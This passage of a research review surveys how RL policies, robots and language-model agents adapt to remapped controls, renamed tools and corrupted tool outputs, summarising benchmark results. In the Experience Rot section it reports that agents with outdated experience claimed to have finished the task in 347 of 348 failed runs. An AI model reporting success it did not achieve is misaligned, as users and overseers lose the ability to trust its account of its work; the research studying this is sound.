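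In *AMAGO*, Grigsby, Fan and Zhu (2023) used a training method that more strongly encourages testing. Their agent learns from the reward it collects over a whole episode, so a test that takes a few steps can still increase the total. In one task, the agent had up to 1,000 steps to reach up to three locations in an unfamiliar maze, and the directions of its controls were reshuffled for every maze. It did nearly as well as it did with ordinary controls. Of three earlier methods, only one made any progress in the smaller mazes, and the larger mazes were too hard for it too.

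In another of their tasks, the agent delivers packages along a road, and only one of four commands drops a package off. The right command differs from road to road, so the agent has to find it by trial and error before its packages run out, and remember it. A version of the agent without memory did much worse. Grigsby and colleagues report how often their agents succeeded, but not whether the first moves in a new maze were tests or attempts to reach the goal.

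### When varied training is not enough

In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Variable Action Spaces*, Sinii, Nikulin and colleagues (2024) examined Algorithm Distillation, which trains a transformer to imitate records of another program learning. The transformer performed worse when the commands were in a new order, and training on reshuffled commands did not help. Sinii and colleagues conclude that the network must be designed so that it cannot tie each output to a fixed meaning.

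Lee and colleagues' model succeeded without such a design, possibly because it had only five commands, so training could cover many of the 120 possible orders. Sinii and colleagues' task used 50 commands in training, each a sequence of three moves. Fifty commands have about 3 × 10⁶⁴ possible orders, so no training set can cover more than a tiny fraction of them.

Sinii and colleagues' solution, Headless-AD, represents each command by a random list of numbers and draws new lists at every training step. The policy receives the lists for all available commands, produces a list of its own, and carries out the command whose list is most similar. Since the numbers are random, the policy can learn what a command does only from its record of outcomes. Headless-AD succeeded in 87% of episodes on average across five sets of commands, some of which contained commands it had never used in training.

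It did so by trying an average of 57 of the 70 available commands. Some of this was a search for the goal, whose location was also unknown. Sinii and colleagues warn that a policy that learns by trying commands may do something harmful before it learns what a command does.

### Unknown controls and changed controls

None of these four experiments changed the mapping during an episode, so the policies had to learn unfamiliar controls but didn't have to abandon a mapping that had just been working. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) treats abandoning a mapping as the more demanding problem, because the agent's record still contains commands from before the change. A policy that plans ahead may infer the wrong mapping from these old commands and act on it with confidence. Lee and colleagues' model would probably have trouble avoiding this, because the moves in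 its record aren't labeled with their order.

A policy may also succeed by recognising a familiar situation. According to *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025), some trained networks match a new task to similar training tasks and act as if they were in one of those. Lee and colleagues' test on 20 unseen orders doesn't rule this out. Because the goal was always in the same corner, the model needed only "stay" and two of the four directions. Swapping the other two directions gives a different order with the same solution, so many of the unseen orders probably had a match in training.

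Sometimes an agent doesn't need to infer the change. Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, give the example of a grid world with a hidden wind. After a while, the wind has pushed the agent to one side, so the agent's position reveals the wind's direction, even to a policy with no memory. At the positions a randomly moving agent reached, knowing the wind improved predictions of the agent's next position by 91% less than in a reference case where position gave no clue.

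Reshuffling the keys avoids this problem, at least when the agent presses them at random. It then wanders in the same way however the keys are assigned, so it can't infer the mapping from its position alone. With four equally likely directions and no walls nearby, knowing the mapping would remove 2 bits of uncertainty about each move. To learn the mapping, the agent has to remember what its earlier presses did.

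### Correcting the commands of an existing policy

A robot with a weak joint or a heavy load often still has the right plan but sends the wrong commands to carry it out. In *RoboAda*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) therefore leave the policy unchanged and correct its commands. Their program uses the robot's movement to calculate which command would have produced it before the change. If the robot sent 10 but moved as if it had sent 5, its commands may have lost half their effect, in which case it should send 20 where it used to send 10.

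A single observation like this could be noise, so the program compares three hypotheses for each axis of movement. The first is that nothing has changed, the second is that every command has a new scale and offset, and the third is that the effect also depends on the robot's state, such as whether it is holding something. The program gives more weight to the hypotheses that better predict the next movements, and gradually discounts old evidence.

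This raised average success from 27.8% to 62.9% across five policies and 11 kinds of physical change, one of which happened partway through an episode. The robot made no separate test movements and could identify a new scale from its ordinary movements within four to six short batches of commands.

Keeping "nothing has changed" as a hypothesis protects the robot from reacting to noise. When Zhang and colleagues randomly disturbed one policy's commands, it succeeded 58.9% of the time without correction. A version of the program that always assumed a new scale and offset reduced this to 50.9%, while the full program raised it to 62.8%.

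None of the 11 changes swapped two channels or reversed a sign. The first two hypotheses couldn't describe a swap, because they relate movement along each axis only to that axis's own command. The method's success with weak joints and heavy loads therefore doesn't show that it could recover from swapped channels or a reversed sign.

Some robots make separate test movements before starting a task. In *SPACE* (2026), a robot makes random movements to estimate which command produces which motion. It keeps adjusting the estimate while it works, because the same command may move it less when it holds a heavy object. *Cross-Controller Transfer via In-Context Behavior Adaptation* (2026) describes a similar method that identifies an unfamiliar robot controller from a calibration record of commands and the motion that followed.

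### ActionShift

Attri's ActionShift covers swaps and reversals directly. It takes policies that already control a simulated robot arm well and freezes them so that they can't learn. It then changes the mapping between the policy's commands and the arm without signalling the change to the policy. It can change the settings described earlier, such as the order, signs and scales of the channels, and it can also delay the commands or reverse the gripper's "open" and "close".

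The four tasks are to pick up a cube and carry it to a goal, push a cube, pull a cube, and stack one cube on another. Policies trained by reinforcement learning succeeded in up to 100% of episodes when a program translated their commands for the true mapping, but in at most 0.7% without translation. A policy trained to imitate demonstrations failed just as badly, so the weakness isn't specific to reinforcement learning.

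A program's success at recovering a changed mapping depended mostly on the information it was given about the possible mappings. On the picking task, a neural network that estimated the hidden settings from ordinary movements never succeeded. A program given the settings that could vary and their possible values succeeded 45.8% of the time. One given nine candidate mappings that included the true one succeeded 98.7% of the time.

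Nine equally likely candidates amount to only 3.2 bits of uncertainty. Six arm channels in any order, each with either sign and any of the seven scales Attri allows, give about 5.4 billion combinations, or 32 bits, before counting the other settings.

The network's accuracy was 29% for the order of the channels and no better than chance for their signs. Adding random movements raised its accuracy on order to 52% but didn't help with the signs, and the network still never completed the task. A single reversed sign can drive the arm away from the cube.

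Attri explains the failure by counting unknowns. If commands can arrive late, a movement may depend on both current and earlier commands, so six channels give 12 inputs. Six tests of one channel each can cover at most six of those inputs. The tests are enough to choose between nine known mappings but not to estimate an unknown one.

### How much did testing add?

The programs that knew the nine candidates could make up to six test movements, none using the gripper, before starting the task. Attri compared a fixed sequence of tests, random tests, and entropy-guided tests, in which the program chooses each movement for its expected information gain. Another version skipped the tests and updated its belief from the task itself. DualABI, Attri's own method, also chooses its tests but can stop early. The table shows the percentage of successful episodes for mappings from the set used in training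 and for new combinations of settings.

| Task and mappings | No separate tests | Fixed tests | Random tests | Entropy-guided tests | DualABI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick, training set | 92.9 | 92.8 | 92.5 | 98.7 | 98.3 |
| Pick, new | 95.8 | 97.0 | 98.0 | 97.5 | 98.3 |
| Push, training set | 98.3 | 98.2 | 94.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Push, new | 99.5 | 98.0 | 99.5 | 98.7 | 99.3 |
| Pull, training set | 95.2 | 97.0 | 94.3 | 97.5 | 96.8 |
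| Pull, new | 93.5 | 92.7 | 99.7 | 98.2 | 97.7 |
| Stack, training set | 94.5 | 94.5 | 92.5 | 91.0 | 94.5 |
| Stack, new | 96.0 | 91.5 | 93.0 | 94.0 | 96.0 |
| Average | 95.7 | 95.2 | 95.5 | 97.0 | 97.6 |

Entropy-guided tests scored 5.8 percentage points higher than fixed tests in the first row, which Attri highlights as a clear success. On the stacking task with mappings from the training set, they had the lowest score. The difference was seven episodes out of 200, so this result is only weak evidence that the tests did harm, but it gives no sign that they helped.

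The program that ran no separate tests succeeded at least 92.9% of the time in every row. Entropy-guided tests beat it by an average of 1.2 percentage points, while random and fixed tests did slightly worse than no tests. Nearly all of the recovery from a success rate of 0.7% or less therefore came from knowing the candidates and updating a belief about them.

The theory predicts this for a task where wrong moves do little harm. Like the agent on flat ground, the arm learns which mapping applies from its first attempts to reach the cube, and it usually has time to correct a mistake. Attri's results provide little evidence about tasks in which the first wrong move would break something, where a small test could be much more useful.

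Tests also appear to help more when there are more possibilities to rule out. For the program that knew only which settings could vary, tests raised success from 36.3% to 45.8% on the picking task and from 63.3% to 67.3% on the pushing task.

Each score in the table comes from only two hidden mappings. Attri repeated most of the tests hundreds of times with different starting conditions, which shows how reliably a method works on those two mappings but not how well it would work on others. A five-point gain could come from one mapping that happens to suit a particular method.

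### When the usual tests fail

How long each test command lasts can still matter. Some of Attri's hidden mappings treat every command as a position to move to, and brief test commands didn't reveal these. Success was zero on the picking task and 0.5% on the pushing task. Holding each test command for longer raised success to 79.0% on picking and 72.2% on pushing.

However, the movements didn't have to be well chosen, as long as the program used their outcomes to update its belief. In a control condition, the arm first flailed and then acted on its updated belief, and it succeeded 72.5% of the time. It never succeeded when it flailed and then acted as if nothing had changed.

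When Attri extended the test phase from 12 steps to 24, success fell to 40.5% for mappings from commands to movements.

### Stopping when the answer no longer matters

DualABI stops testing when the remaining uncertainty would make little difference to the task. It takes the mapping it considers most probable, translates a sample of the task's movements into commands for that mapping, and calculates how wrong each movement would be if another candidate were true. It then weights these errors by the probability of each candidate:

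regret = Σ P(mapping j) × average error if mapping j is true

For example, suppose DualABI gives a 70% probability to the normal mapping and 30% to one that reverses up and down. If the task is to push a cube sideways, both mappings produce the same movements, so the regret is zero and no further test is needed. If the arm has to rise 2 cm, a command chosen for the normal mapping would lower it 2 cm under the reversed one, an error of 4 cm. The regret is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 cm, which may justify another test.

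On the picking and pushing tasks, DualABI averaged 2.89 test movements, compared with 6.00 for entropy-guided testing. Their success rates were about the same, at 99.0% and 98.7%. Results were similar on the other two tasks. When Attri combined it with the policy trained on demonstrations, DualABI made no test movements for mappings from the training set.

The comparison doesn't show how much of the saving comes from measuring regret. The entropy-guided program always used its full allowance of six tests, even if one mapping was already certain after two. A program that stopped as soon as one mapping was nearly certain might have avoided many of the same tests.

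### Why identification can't overcome delay

When commands arrived two to four steps late, even the program that knew the true mapping usually failed. It succeeded in 32.2% of episodes on the pulling task, 15.3% on pushing, 2.7% on picking and none on stacking. Testing can reveal a delay, but a policy that chooses each command from the arm's current position will still send commands that are out of date when they take effect.

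If a robot arm starts 8 cm from a cube and always commands a correction of half its current distance, the distance falls to 4 cm, then 2, then 1 when there is no delay. With a delay of two steps, the arm doesn't move at first, so it sends the full 4 cm correction three times. It reaches the cube after four steps but overshoots it by 6 cm because earlier commands are still taking effect. With a delay of four steps, its swings past the cube would grow larger each time.

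Attri trained a new policy that takes its last four commands as input along with the current state, which gives it the information to anticipate where the arm will be when the next command takes effect. Given the true mapping, this policy succeeded in 52.8% of picking episodes and 41.5% of pushing episodes. When a program had to infer the mapping from the task, the success rates were 36.0% and 38.7%. Success depends on both the right mapping and a policy that allows for the delay.

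A policy that plans several steps at once can also handle delay by skipping planned commands that are already out of date. Zhang and colleagues' program corrects each batch of planned commands and skips the outdated ones once it has identified a delay.

### Two ways for a damaged robot to recover

Damage also changes what a robot's commands do, since the same motor signal moves a broken leg differently from an intact one. Two well-known robots recovered from damage in very different ways.

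Bongard, Zykov and Lipson (2006), in *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling*, built a robot that works out its own structure. As The Future of Things' *Self Modeling Robot* describes it, the robot first moves at random and measures how its body tilts. It then creates several competing models of itself that could explain the measurements, and performs the action for which the models' predictions differ most. It replaces the models that fit the result poorly with variations of the better ones, and repeats the cycle. Once a model is good enough, the robot uses it to work out a way to walk.

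These are test actions in the full sense, because the robot chooses them for what they will reveal.

Bongard wanted the robot to make as few movements as possible. Earlier robots might have needed hundreds of thousands of trials to recover, and Bongard told Scientific American that a planetary rover might damage itself further or fall off a cliff in the process. Bongard's robot also keeps creating new models, so unlike a program that considers only nine candidates, it can recover even if none of its first guesses is right.

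*Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2015) showed that a robot can recover from damage without finding out what is wrong. Before any damage, a program used a simulation of the intact six-legged robot to find thousands of ways to walk and predict the speed of each. After damage, the robot tries a promising gait and measures its speed. If the gait works badly, the program lowers the predicted speeds of similar gaits and tries a different kind. It stops when it finds a gait nearly as fast as the highest speed still predicted, which usually takes less than two minutes.

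These trials are also tests, but they reveal which gait works rather than which leg is broken. In the grid world, this would mean trying keys until one moves the agent left, without working out how the others have changed. This approach needs no list of possible faults, and it can cope with damage nobody anticipated as long as some gait in the collection still works.

A damaged robot that has only found a gait for walking forward would need to search again to do anything else, such as turn around or climb a step. A robot with an accurate model of its new body could use the same model to plan those movements.

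## Do language-model agents work out tools whose names have been reassigned?

The strongest language-model agents usually find a tool again after its name has changed, but mostly by trying one name after another, even when their own records indicate which name to try next. The main evidence is Toh and colleagues' experiment with 28 meaninglessly named tools, the source of several earlier examples.

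An episode consists of five tasks, such as finding an encrypted file, decoding it and decrypting it. Each task needs four tools and a final submission, so an agent that knows its tools can finish in five actions. It may use up to 100 actions. At first, the agent sees only the tools' names. Nine tools need no input, so one call to each shows what it does. Calling any of the other 19 without input returns an error that lists the inputs it expects, and a second call with those inputs produces a result. An agent could therefore identify all 28 tools in 47 calls (9 + 2 × 19).

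Four times per episode, between tasks, seven tool names change places in the closed chain described earlier. Each tool labels its output fields with its own meaningless codes and keeps those codes when its name changes. An agent that has seen a tool's output before can therefore recognise the renamed tool from a single call.

### How often agents finished

Toh and colleagues ran 15 models on 20 episodes each. They tested two disturbances besides reassignment, which had similar effects. Random timeouts reduced average completion from 32% to 26%, and time limits reduced it to 19%. The time limits gave the agent ten actions to finish certain tasks once it had made a particular call. With all three disturbances together, average completion was 3%.

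The table shows the percentage of episodes in which a model solved all five tasks. One episode is worth five points.

| Model | Ordinary names | Meaningless names | With reassignment | With timeouts | With time limits | With all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 70 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100 | 100 | 90 | 85 | 65 | 25 |
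| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 60 | 35 | 50 | 40 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 95 | 55 | 25 | 35 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 45 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Average of all 15 | 93 | 32 | 23 | 26 | 19 | 3 |

Few models scored near the 23% average under reassignment. Three completed at least 90% of their episodes, and ten completed none. Most of those ten had already failed before any name changed. GPT-5.4 Mini, for example, solved only one task in 20 episodes when the names were meaningless but stable, so its score of zero under reassignment shows that it couldn't discover tools in the first place, rather than that it couldn't rediscover them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which fell from 45% to zero, is a clearer case of failing to recover.

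Claude Sonnet 5 completed every episode under reassignment. It completed none under all three disturbances, but still solved an average of 2.85 of the five tasks. An agent that recovers by searching needs many actions, and the time limits restrict how many it can take.

### Following the chain

Toh and colleagues describe a cheaper way to recover, which they call cycle tracing. Suppose an agent needs to read a file, and three names have changed places:

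| Name | Tool before | Tool now |
|---|---|---|
| fn_a1 | read a file | list processes |
| fn_b2 | ping a host | read a file |
| fn_c3 | list processes | ping a host |

The agent knows only the first two columns. It calls fn_a1 to read the file but gets a list of processes. According to its records, the process tool used to be named fn_c3. Each tool has only one name, so fn_c3 must now run a different tool, and the agent calls it next. It finds that fn_c3 now runs the ping tool, which used to be named fn_b2, so it calls fn_b2 and that reads the file.

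This took three calls, two more than the agent would have needed if the names hadn't changed. It also learned the new names of the other two tools. In a chain of seven, the same method takes six extra calls. The agent doesn't have to know how long the chain is, because it stops when a call reaches the right tool. If a tool still has its old name, the first call works and the agent needs no extra calls.

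The expected cost of 4.25 extra actions per task, given earlier, depends on how likely it is that none of the task's four tools has moved:

21/28 × 20/27 × 19/26 × 18/25 ≈ 0.29

In the other 71% of cases, the agent makes the six extra calls. One trace is enough even if the task needs several of the moved tools, because it passes through all seven names. An agent that tries the other names at random would need 14 extra calls on average to find one moved tool.

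### What recovery cost in practice

At high reasoning effort, Gemini 3.1 Pro used 23.7 extra actions per later task beyond the minimum of five, 5.6 times as many as cycle tracing is expected to take. Claude Sonnet 5 used 31.9 extra actions, or 7.5 times as many as expected with cycle tracing.

Such figures include actions that the agent would have taken even without a change. Reassignment added about 18.8 actions per task for Gemini and 20.6 for Sonnet, or 4.4 and 4.8 times the expected number. Most of the difference between the two models comes from Sonnet generally using more actions.

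Some of the remaining actions were calls in the correct form that failed for another reason, such as naming a file that doesn't exist. When Toh and colleagues left these out, the ratios fell to 3.6 and 5.2. With both corrections, the change added 12.2 actions for Gemini and 15.2 for Sonnet. A task needs one moved tool on average, so these increases are close to the 14 calls a random search would take.

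The measure described earlier tests this more directly. It compares how often a model took the next step in the chain within three actions of seeing a change with how often an agent choosing at random would.

| Model and reasoning effort | Took the next step | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 11.0% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high, with memory | 12.8% | 10.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low | 14.0% | 10.6% |
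| Claude Sonnet 5, medium | 11.9% | 10.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high | 14.1% | 10.6% |

Gemini did no better than chance. Sonnet did slightly better than chance at low and high effort (p < 0.01 for both). At high effort, Sonnet took the next step in the chain about 85 times in 604 opportunities, compared with 64 expected by chance. A model that followed the chain deliberately 4% of the time and otherwise chose at random would produce the same result. The 604 opportunities came from 20 episodes, so they are not independent, and the p-value may overstate how certain the excess is. Even if the excess is real, Sonnet missed nearly every chance to use the more efficient method.

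### Was searching a mistake?

Toh and colleagues conclude that the models have a gap in their reasoning, because they keep a map of their tools but can't use it to work out what has changed. The chain-following rates support the narrower claim that the models hardly ever traced the chain, but it is less clear whether they should have.

The expected value of 4.25 applies to an agent that identified all 28 tools during the first task. Neither model did so in any run. By the end of that task, they had successfully used only 21 or 22 tools on average. Leaving some tools untried was sensible, since the first task needs only four and an agent can't know which others it will need later. But if an agent knows 21 tools and the other seven are a random selection, it has all the entries it needs to trace a known tool only about 13% of the time.

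Records with a gap are still useful. If an unfamiliar tool responds, its old name must be one the agent had not yet identified, which leaves about seven candidates instead of 27. The models' tables were also good enough when the names stayed the same. By the fifth task, Gemini needed only 5.7 actions and Sonnet 7.0, close to the minimum of five. When the names were reassigned, they needed 24.3 and 43.2.

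The table also becomes less accurate with each change. About 29% of the time, none of the tools a task needs has moved, so the agent gets no sign that seven of its entries are now wrong. The next change may then join old and new errors into a longer chain. If an agent never corrected its table, about two-thirds of the names would have moved at least once after four changes. So even if an agent always traced the chain when it noticed a problem, its figure would probably exceed 4.25 in later tasks, as Toh and colleagues acknowledge.

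Tracing takes fewer calls than a random search only if few names have moved. If the benchmark shuffled all 28 names at random, the chain containing a given tool would be 14.5 names long on average, and following it would take as many calls as a random search. An agent that has just met its first wrong tool can't tell whether few or many names have moved, but it should soon find out, because most of the names it tries still work. In later tasks at high effort, Sonnet made about 91 calls per episode to names that had not moved in the latest change, although its tasks required only about 12.

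Finally, the agents had little reason to use fewer actions. An episode counts as complete whether a task takes five actions or 95, and Sonnet completed every episode. As with the earlier agent on flat ground, a wasteful method is not necessarily a poor decision when extra actions carry no penalty. A fairer test of whether models can reason along the chain would give them a complete table and allow only ten or 12 actions per task.

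### Persisting, retrying and giving up

Agents usually discover that a name has changed by calling it, so some stale calls are unavoidable. With four tools per task and a quarter of the names moved, about one such call per task is unavoidable. Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 0.93, so it hardly persisted with old names. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 2.33, Gemini 3.1 Pro 2.75 and Qwen 3.6 27B 3.67. Sonnet completed more episodes than Gemini 3.5 Flash despite making more than twice as many stale calls, so persisting did not prevent success. GPT-5.4 Mini made almost no stale calls, probably because it had learned hardly any names to persist with.

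In one of Qwen's episodes, the name of a file-search tool was reassigned to a different tool, and calls to that name began to return empty lists. Qwen kept calling it with different search terms, suggesting that "maybe the archive file has a numeric suffix". An empty list is a normal result for a file search, so the first repeat was reasonable. But if Qwen had compared the codes in the output with those from earlier searches, it would have seen that it was calling a different tool.

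After a random timeout, Sonnet 5 immediately retried the same call 72% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 39% and GPT-OSS 20B never. Toh and colleagues interpret a high rate of immediate retries as a sign that a model can tell noise from a real change. But Gemini 3.5 Flash completed 85% of these episodes, even though it retried immediately only 13% of the time and later in only another 6% of cases. An agent that was only trying out a tool loses little by moving on to another.

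The cause of a failure should be harder to identify when calls can time out and tool names can also be reassigned. GPT-5.4's rate of returning to a call that had timed out fell from 59% to 44%. But the rate fell for eight of the 15 models and rose for the other seven, so there is no consistent effect.

When Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash failed, they had almost always used all their available actions, whereas nine of the 15 models ended the session early in at least 97% of their failures. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in every failure, so their low scores are partly due to stopping when they might still have found the tools they needed.

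### More reasoning and better memory

Higher reasoning effort helped agents complete tasks when tool names had been reassigned. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 10% of these episodes at low effort and 90% at high effort. All 18 of its low-effort failures came from giving up early. Sonnet 5 improved from 60% to 100% and never gave up at any effort level. Its low-effort failures came from running out of actions, and it repeated fewer searches when it reasoned more.

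The extra reasoning did not lead Sonnet to the more efficient method, as its chain-following rates show. Toh and colleagues describe higher effort as making the search more exhaustive but using far more resources, yet their counts of generated tokens (words or parts of words) don't show a consistent increase. Gemini used between 3,332 and 3,382 tokens per solved task at every effort level. Sonnet used the most per solved task at low effort, 13,274, compared with 11,652 at high effort, because it used so many tokens on tasks it failed.

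Toh and colleagues also gave four models a written memory that covered what each name does and which procedures had solved earlier tasks. Completion rose by an average of 14 percentage points when names were reassigned and by 8 points when they were not, so about half of the gain was unrelated to recovering from a change. Qwen's stale calls fell from 3.67 to 2.05 per task, while those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 2.38 to 2.76, perhaps because it recorded names and failed to correct them.

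Memory reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's exact repeats of earlier calls from 38 to 25 per episode but did not make the model follow the chain significantly more often than chance. In one episode, the model chose to "clear the previous tool mapping" because the names might have changed again. Toh and colleagues give this as an example of good memory management. But three-quarters of the names still worked, and an agent needs the old names of the others for cycle tracing. Marking the entries as doubtful would have avoided stale beliefs without losing this information.

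In these experiments, even the agents without a written memory could look back over the whole session, so the results don't show whether an agent does better or worse with outdated experience than with none. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Experience Rot* with six newer models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M3. In their tests, the tools keep their names, but one detail of how to use them changes. For example, a calendar that used to take a list of "attendees" now expects "guests" instead. If the agent uses the old word, the calendar reports that it has accepted the request but saves the event with no participants.

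When the documentation fully described the current version, agents without experience succeeded in 88% to 100% of tasks, depending on the type of change, while agents with experience of the old version succeeded in 26% to 49%. At most 6% of the experienced agents looked anything up before making their first change, whereas agents without experience looked up the documentation in every run when it was the only source of the field names. In 347 of 348 failed runs, the agent reported at the end that it had done the task.

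When the documentation didn't say what a value meant, valid experience helped agents more and outdated experience hurt them more. Agents had to guess, for instance, whether priority 1 was the highest or the lowest. They succeeded 63% of the time without experience, 100% with valid experience, and 23% with outdated experience.

Xu and colleagues found the same failure with conversation histories, memory files, retrieved notes and saved skills, and it got worse as agents completed more tasks before the update. Telling the agents about the update barely helped. Checking the saved result after each change did work, but it more than doubled the number of model calls. Agents also copied checking from earlier tasks. When the researchers wrote the earlier task themselves and included a single check, most of the harm disappeared.

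The difference from ScrambleToolBench is largely in what an agent can learn from a wrong call. In ScrambleToolBench, calling a tool by its old name returns another tool's output, so even an agent that isn't looking for a change sees evidence of one. Xu and colleagues' services returned the same message for right and wrong calls, so agents could find the error only by deliberately testing for it, and experience had made them less likely to do so.

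### Learning tools that lack documentation

An agent whose tools have new names faces the same problem as one whose tools were never properly documented, but it must also discard its old beliefs. *OpaqueToolsBench* (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) studies the simpler case of poorly documented tools, using GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. In its method, ToolObserver, an agent attempts a task, then a second model reads the record and writes descriptions of the tools. The agent tries again with these descriptions, and the cycle repeats until they stop changing.

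In one set of tasks, each with two to four simple functions, the researchers removed the functions' names and descriptions. GPT-5 succeeded in 80% of tasks with ToolObserver and 44% with an earlier method that tests each tool separately before the task begins. The earlier method also used about 7.5 times as much text for exploration, because it tested hundreds of tools that the task didn't need.

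In a version that gave agents the tools' real descriptions but no list of inputs, the agents repeatedly called the tools with no inputs and completed none of the tasks. Success rose to 86% with ToolObserver, compared with 95% with full documentation. The agents could therefore supply the right inputs, but they needed a separate step in which a model examined the failed calls and wrote down what was missing.

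Agents had much more trouble with tools whose behaviour shows only over many calls. In a chess game, the agent picked one of several chess programs to suggest each move. When each program was strongest in a different phase of the game, GPT-5 chose the best one 23.5% of the time without documentation, 40.1% with ToolObserver and 64.4% with full documentation. When the programs differed only in overall strength, the figures were 24.9%, 29.1% and 100%. A single call shows what a file reader does but not how strong a chess program is, because weak programs also return legal and often sensible moves. To tell a weak program from a strong one, an agent needs many games or a well-chosen comparison on the same position.

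Ashok, Thomason and May (2026) tested this kind of investigation on its own in *Toward Interactive Understanding of Code APIs*. A model had to describe what a hidden Python function did by sending it inputs and seeing the outputs. It could choose any inputs and decide when to stop. The best model, Claude 4 Opus, scored 2 or less out of 5 on its descriptions of over 45% of the 741 functions. Most models did no better when they could choose the inputs than when they saw only two fixed examples.

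Nearly all the failures of the three strongest models came from reasoning errors or too little exploration. Models often became confident in a hypothesis and stopped early, and some of their final descriptions contradicted results they had already seen. Agents in ScrambleToolBench searched exhaustively, but an agent looking for a file reader can tell that it hasn't found one yet, while a model describing a hidden function has to judge for itself whether its description is complete. The models describing hidden functions were also older, so the result may not hold for current ones.

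Ashok and colleagues found that training can improve this behaviour. They rewarded a small model, Qwen3-8B, for its choice of tests as well as its descriptions. The judge was a copy of the same model with access to the true function, so it could identify useful tests. After training, Qwen3-8B explored more and matched GPT-5-mini. Training on worked examples alone made no difference.

### Do agents learn meanings or names?

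Many developers train agents by having a stronger model complete tasks and then teaching the agent to imitate its actions. An agent trained this way might learn what each action does, or only which word tends to come next. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these apart by replacing the names of actions in 16 environments with synonyms or meaningless symbols. They gave the agent an accurate description of what each renamed action did. Unlike the agents in ScrambleToolBench, it only had to read the instructions.

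Most models without this training coped well with the new names, but the results for trained agents were mixed. In a simulated online shop, the middle-sized version of the agent AgentLM scored 61.2 with the original names, 4.4 with synonyms and 3.1 with symbols. When "click" became "press", one trained agent persisted with "click" even though each error message listed "find" and "press" as the only valid actions.

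Other agents kept at least part of what they had learned when the names changed. In the same shop, training raised Qwen3-14B's score from 9.6 to 88.9, and it still scored above 80 with new names. In a simulated science laboratory, training raised Gemma3-12B's score from 38.7 to 84.7, but it scored only 57.1 and 50.6 in two tests with new names. It had learned something about what the actions do, but much of its gain depended on their names.

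Gu and colleagues also measured how strongly an agent prefers the old names when both work. For each task, they calculated

(uses of the old name + 1) / (uses of the new name + 1)

and took the geometric mean over all tasks. An agent that used the old name nine times and the new one once would score 5 on that task, and an agent with no preference would score 1. AgentLM scored 15.5 in a simulated household but only 1.0 in the online shop, where its performance had collapsed. Having no preference when both names are available therefore doesn't mean that an agent can manage with the new name alone.

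Language models have long relied too heavily on names. *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) gives an example in which Python code swaps the functions "len" and "print", and GPT-3.5 is asked to write another function under a similar swap. The model used the names in their ordinary sense, even after seeing two correct examples.

How an agent is trained appears to affect how well it handles renamed tools. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, trained the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, either by imitation or by reinforcement learning. They then replaced the tool names with random identifiers but kept the descriptions. The imitation-trained agent made many more invalid calls, and this problem worsened with longer training. The agent trained by reinforcement learning also lost some accuracy, but less.

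When a call returned a notice that the tool was obsolete, along with the name of its replacement, the imitation-trained agent often carried on as if the call had succeeded. Lv and colleagues suggest that this is because the agent had learned only from successful demonstrations, in which every result confirmed the previous action, so it had never needed to change course. An agent trained by reinforcement learning makes its own mistakes during training and receives less reward if it ignores them.

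The researchers tested a remedy by altering some of the demonstrations. Some included an unexpected reply followed by a correct response to it, some ended in a justified refusal, and others used different tool names. After the longest ordinary training, redirecting the agent to another tool lowered its accuracy by 45.3 percentage points. The drop was 5.3 points with all three changes, 34.2 with only the different tool names, and 3.2 with only the unexpected replies.

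## Do language-model agents test a tool that no longer does what its name says?

There is little evidence that language-model agents run deliberate tests when a familiar tool starts returning wrong results, and some use the results even after noticing a problem. A name such as "web_search" leads agents to strongly expect a particular function, unlike the meaningless names in ScrambleToolBench. A faulty tool may also return a normal-looking page of results and no error.

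An agent can be right to trust a tool that contradicts it. Suppose an agent is 80% sure of an answer and divides the other 20% equally among ten alternatives. It expects its search tool to be right 95% of the time and otherwise to return any of the wrong answers with equal probability. If the search returns one of the alternatives, Bayes' rule raises that alternative's probability from 2% to about 80%, so the agent should change its answer.

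If an agent starts out 99% sure of its answer and a search returns a different one, it should keep its own, because the new answer has only a 16% chance of being right. It should also suspect the tool, since the probability that the search was wrong rises from 5% to 84%. A question whose answer the agent already knows is therefore a good test of a familiar tool.

### Passing on corrupted results

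*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* measured how often 14 models accept wrong results from three tools. In web search results, the researchers replaced the right answer with an outdated answer or one easily confused with it, such as Olaf Scholz as the current German chancellor. They replaced a main claim in each summary from a helper agent with a false one. They also multiplied or divided every number in a code executor's output by a factor of up to two, and reversed the numbers' signs in half of the problems.

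On average, the models repeated wrong search answers in their final answers 68.0% of the time, compared with 40.1% for false claims in summaries and 35.5% for wrong calculations. No model had a low rate for all three kinds of error. Muse Glimmer 30B, for example, repeated 4.9% of the wrong calculations but 67.7% of the wrong search answers. In a smaller search test, four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, repeated roughly half of the wrong answers.

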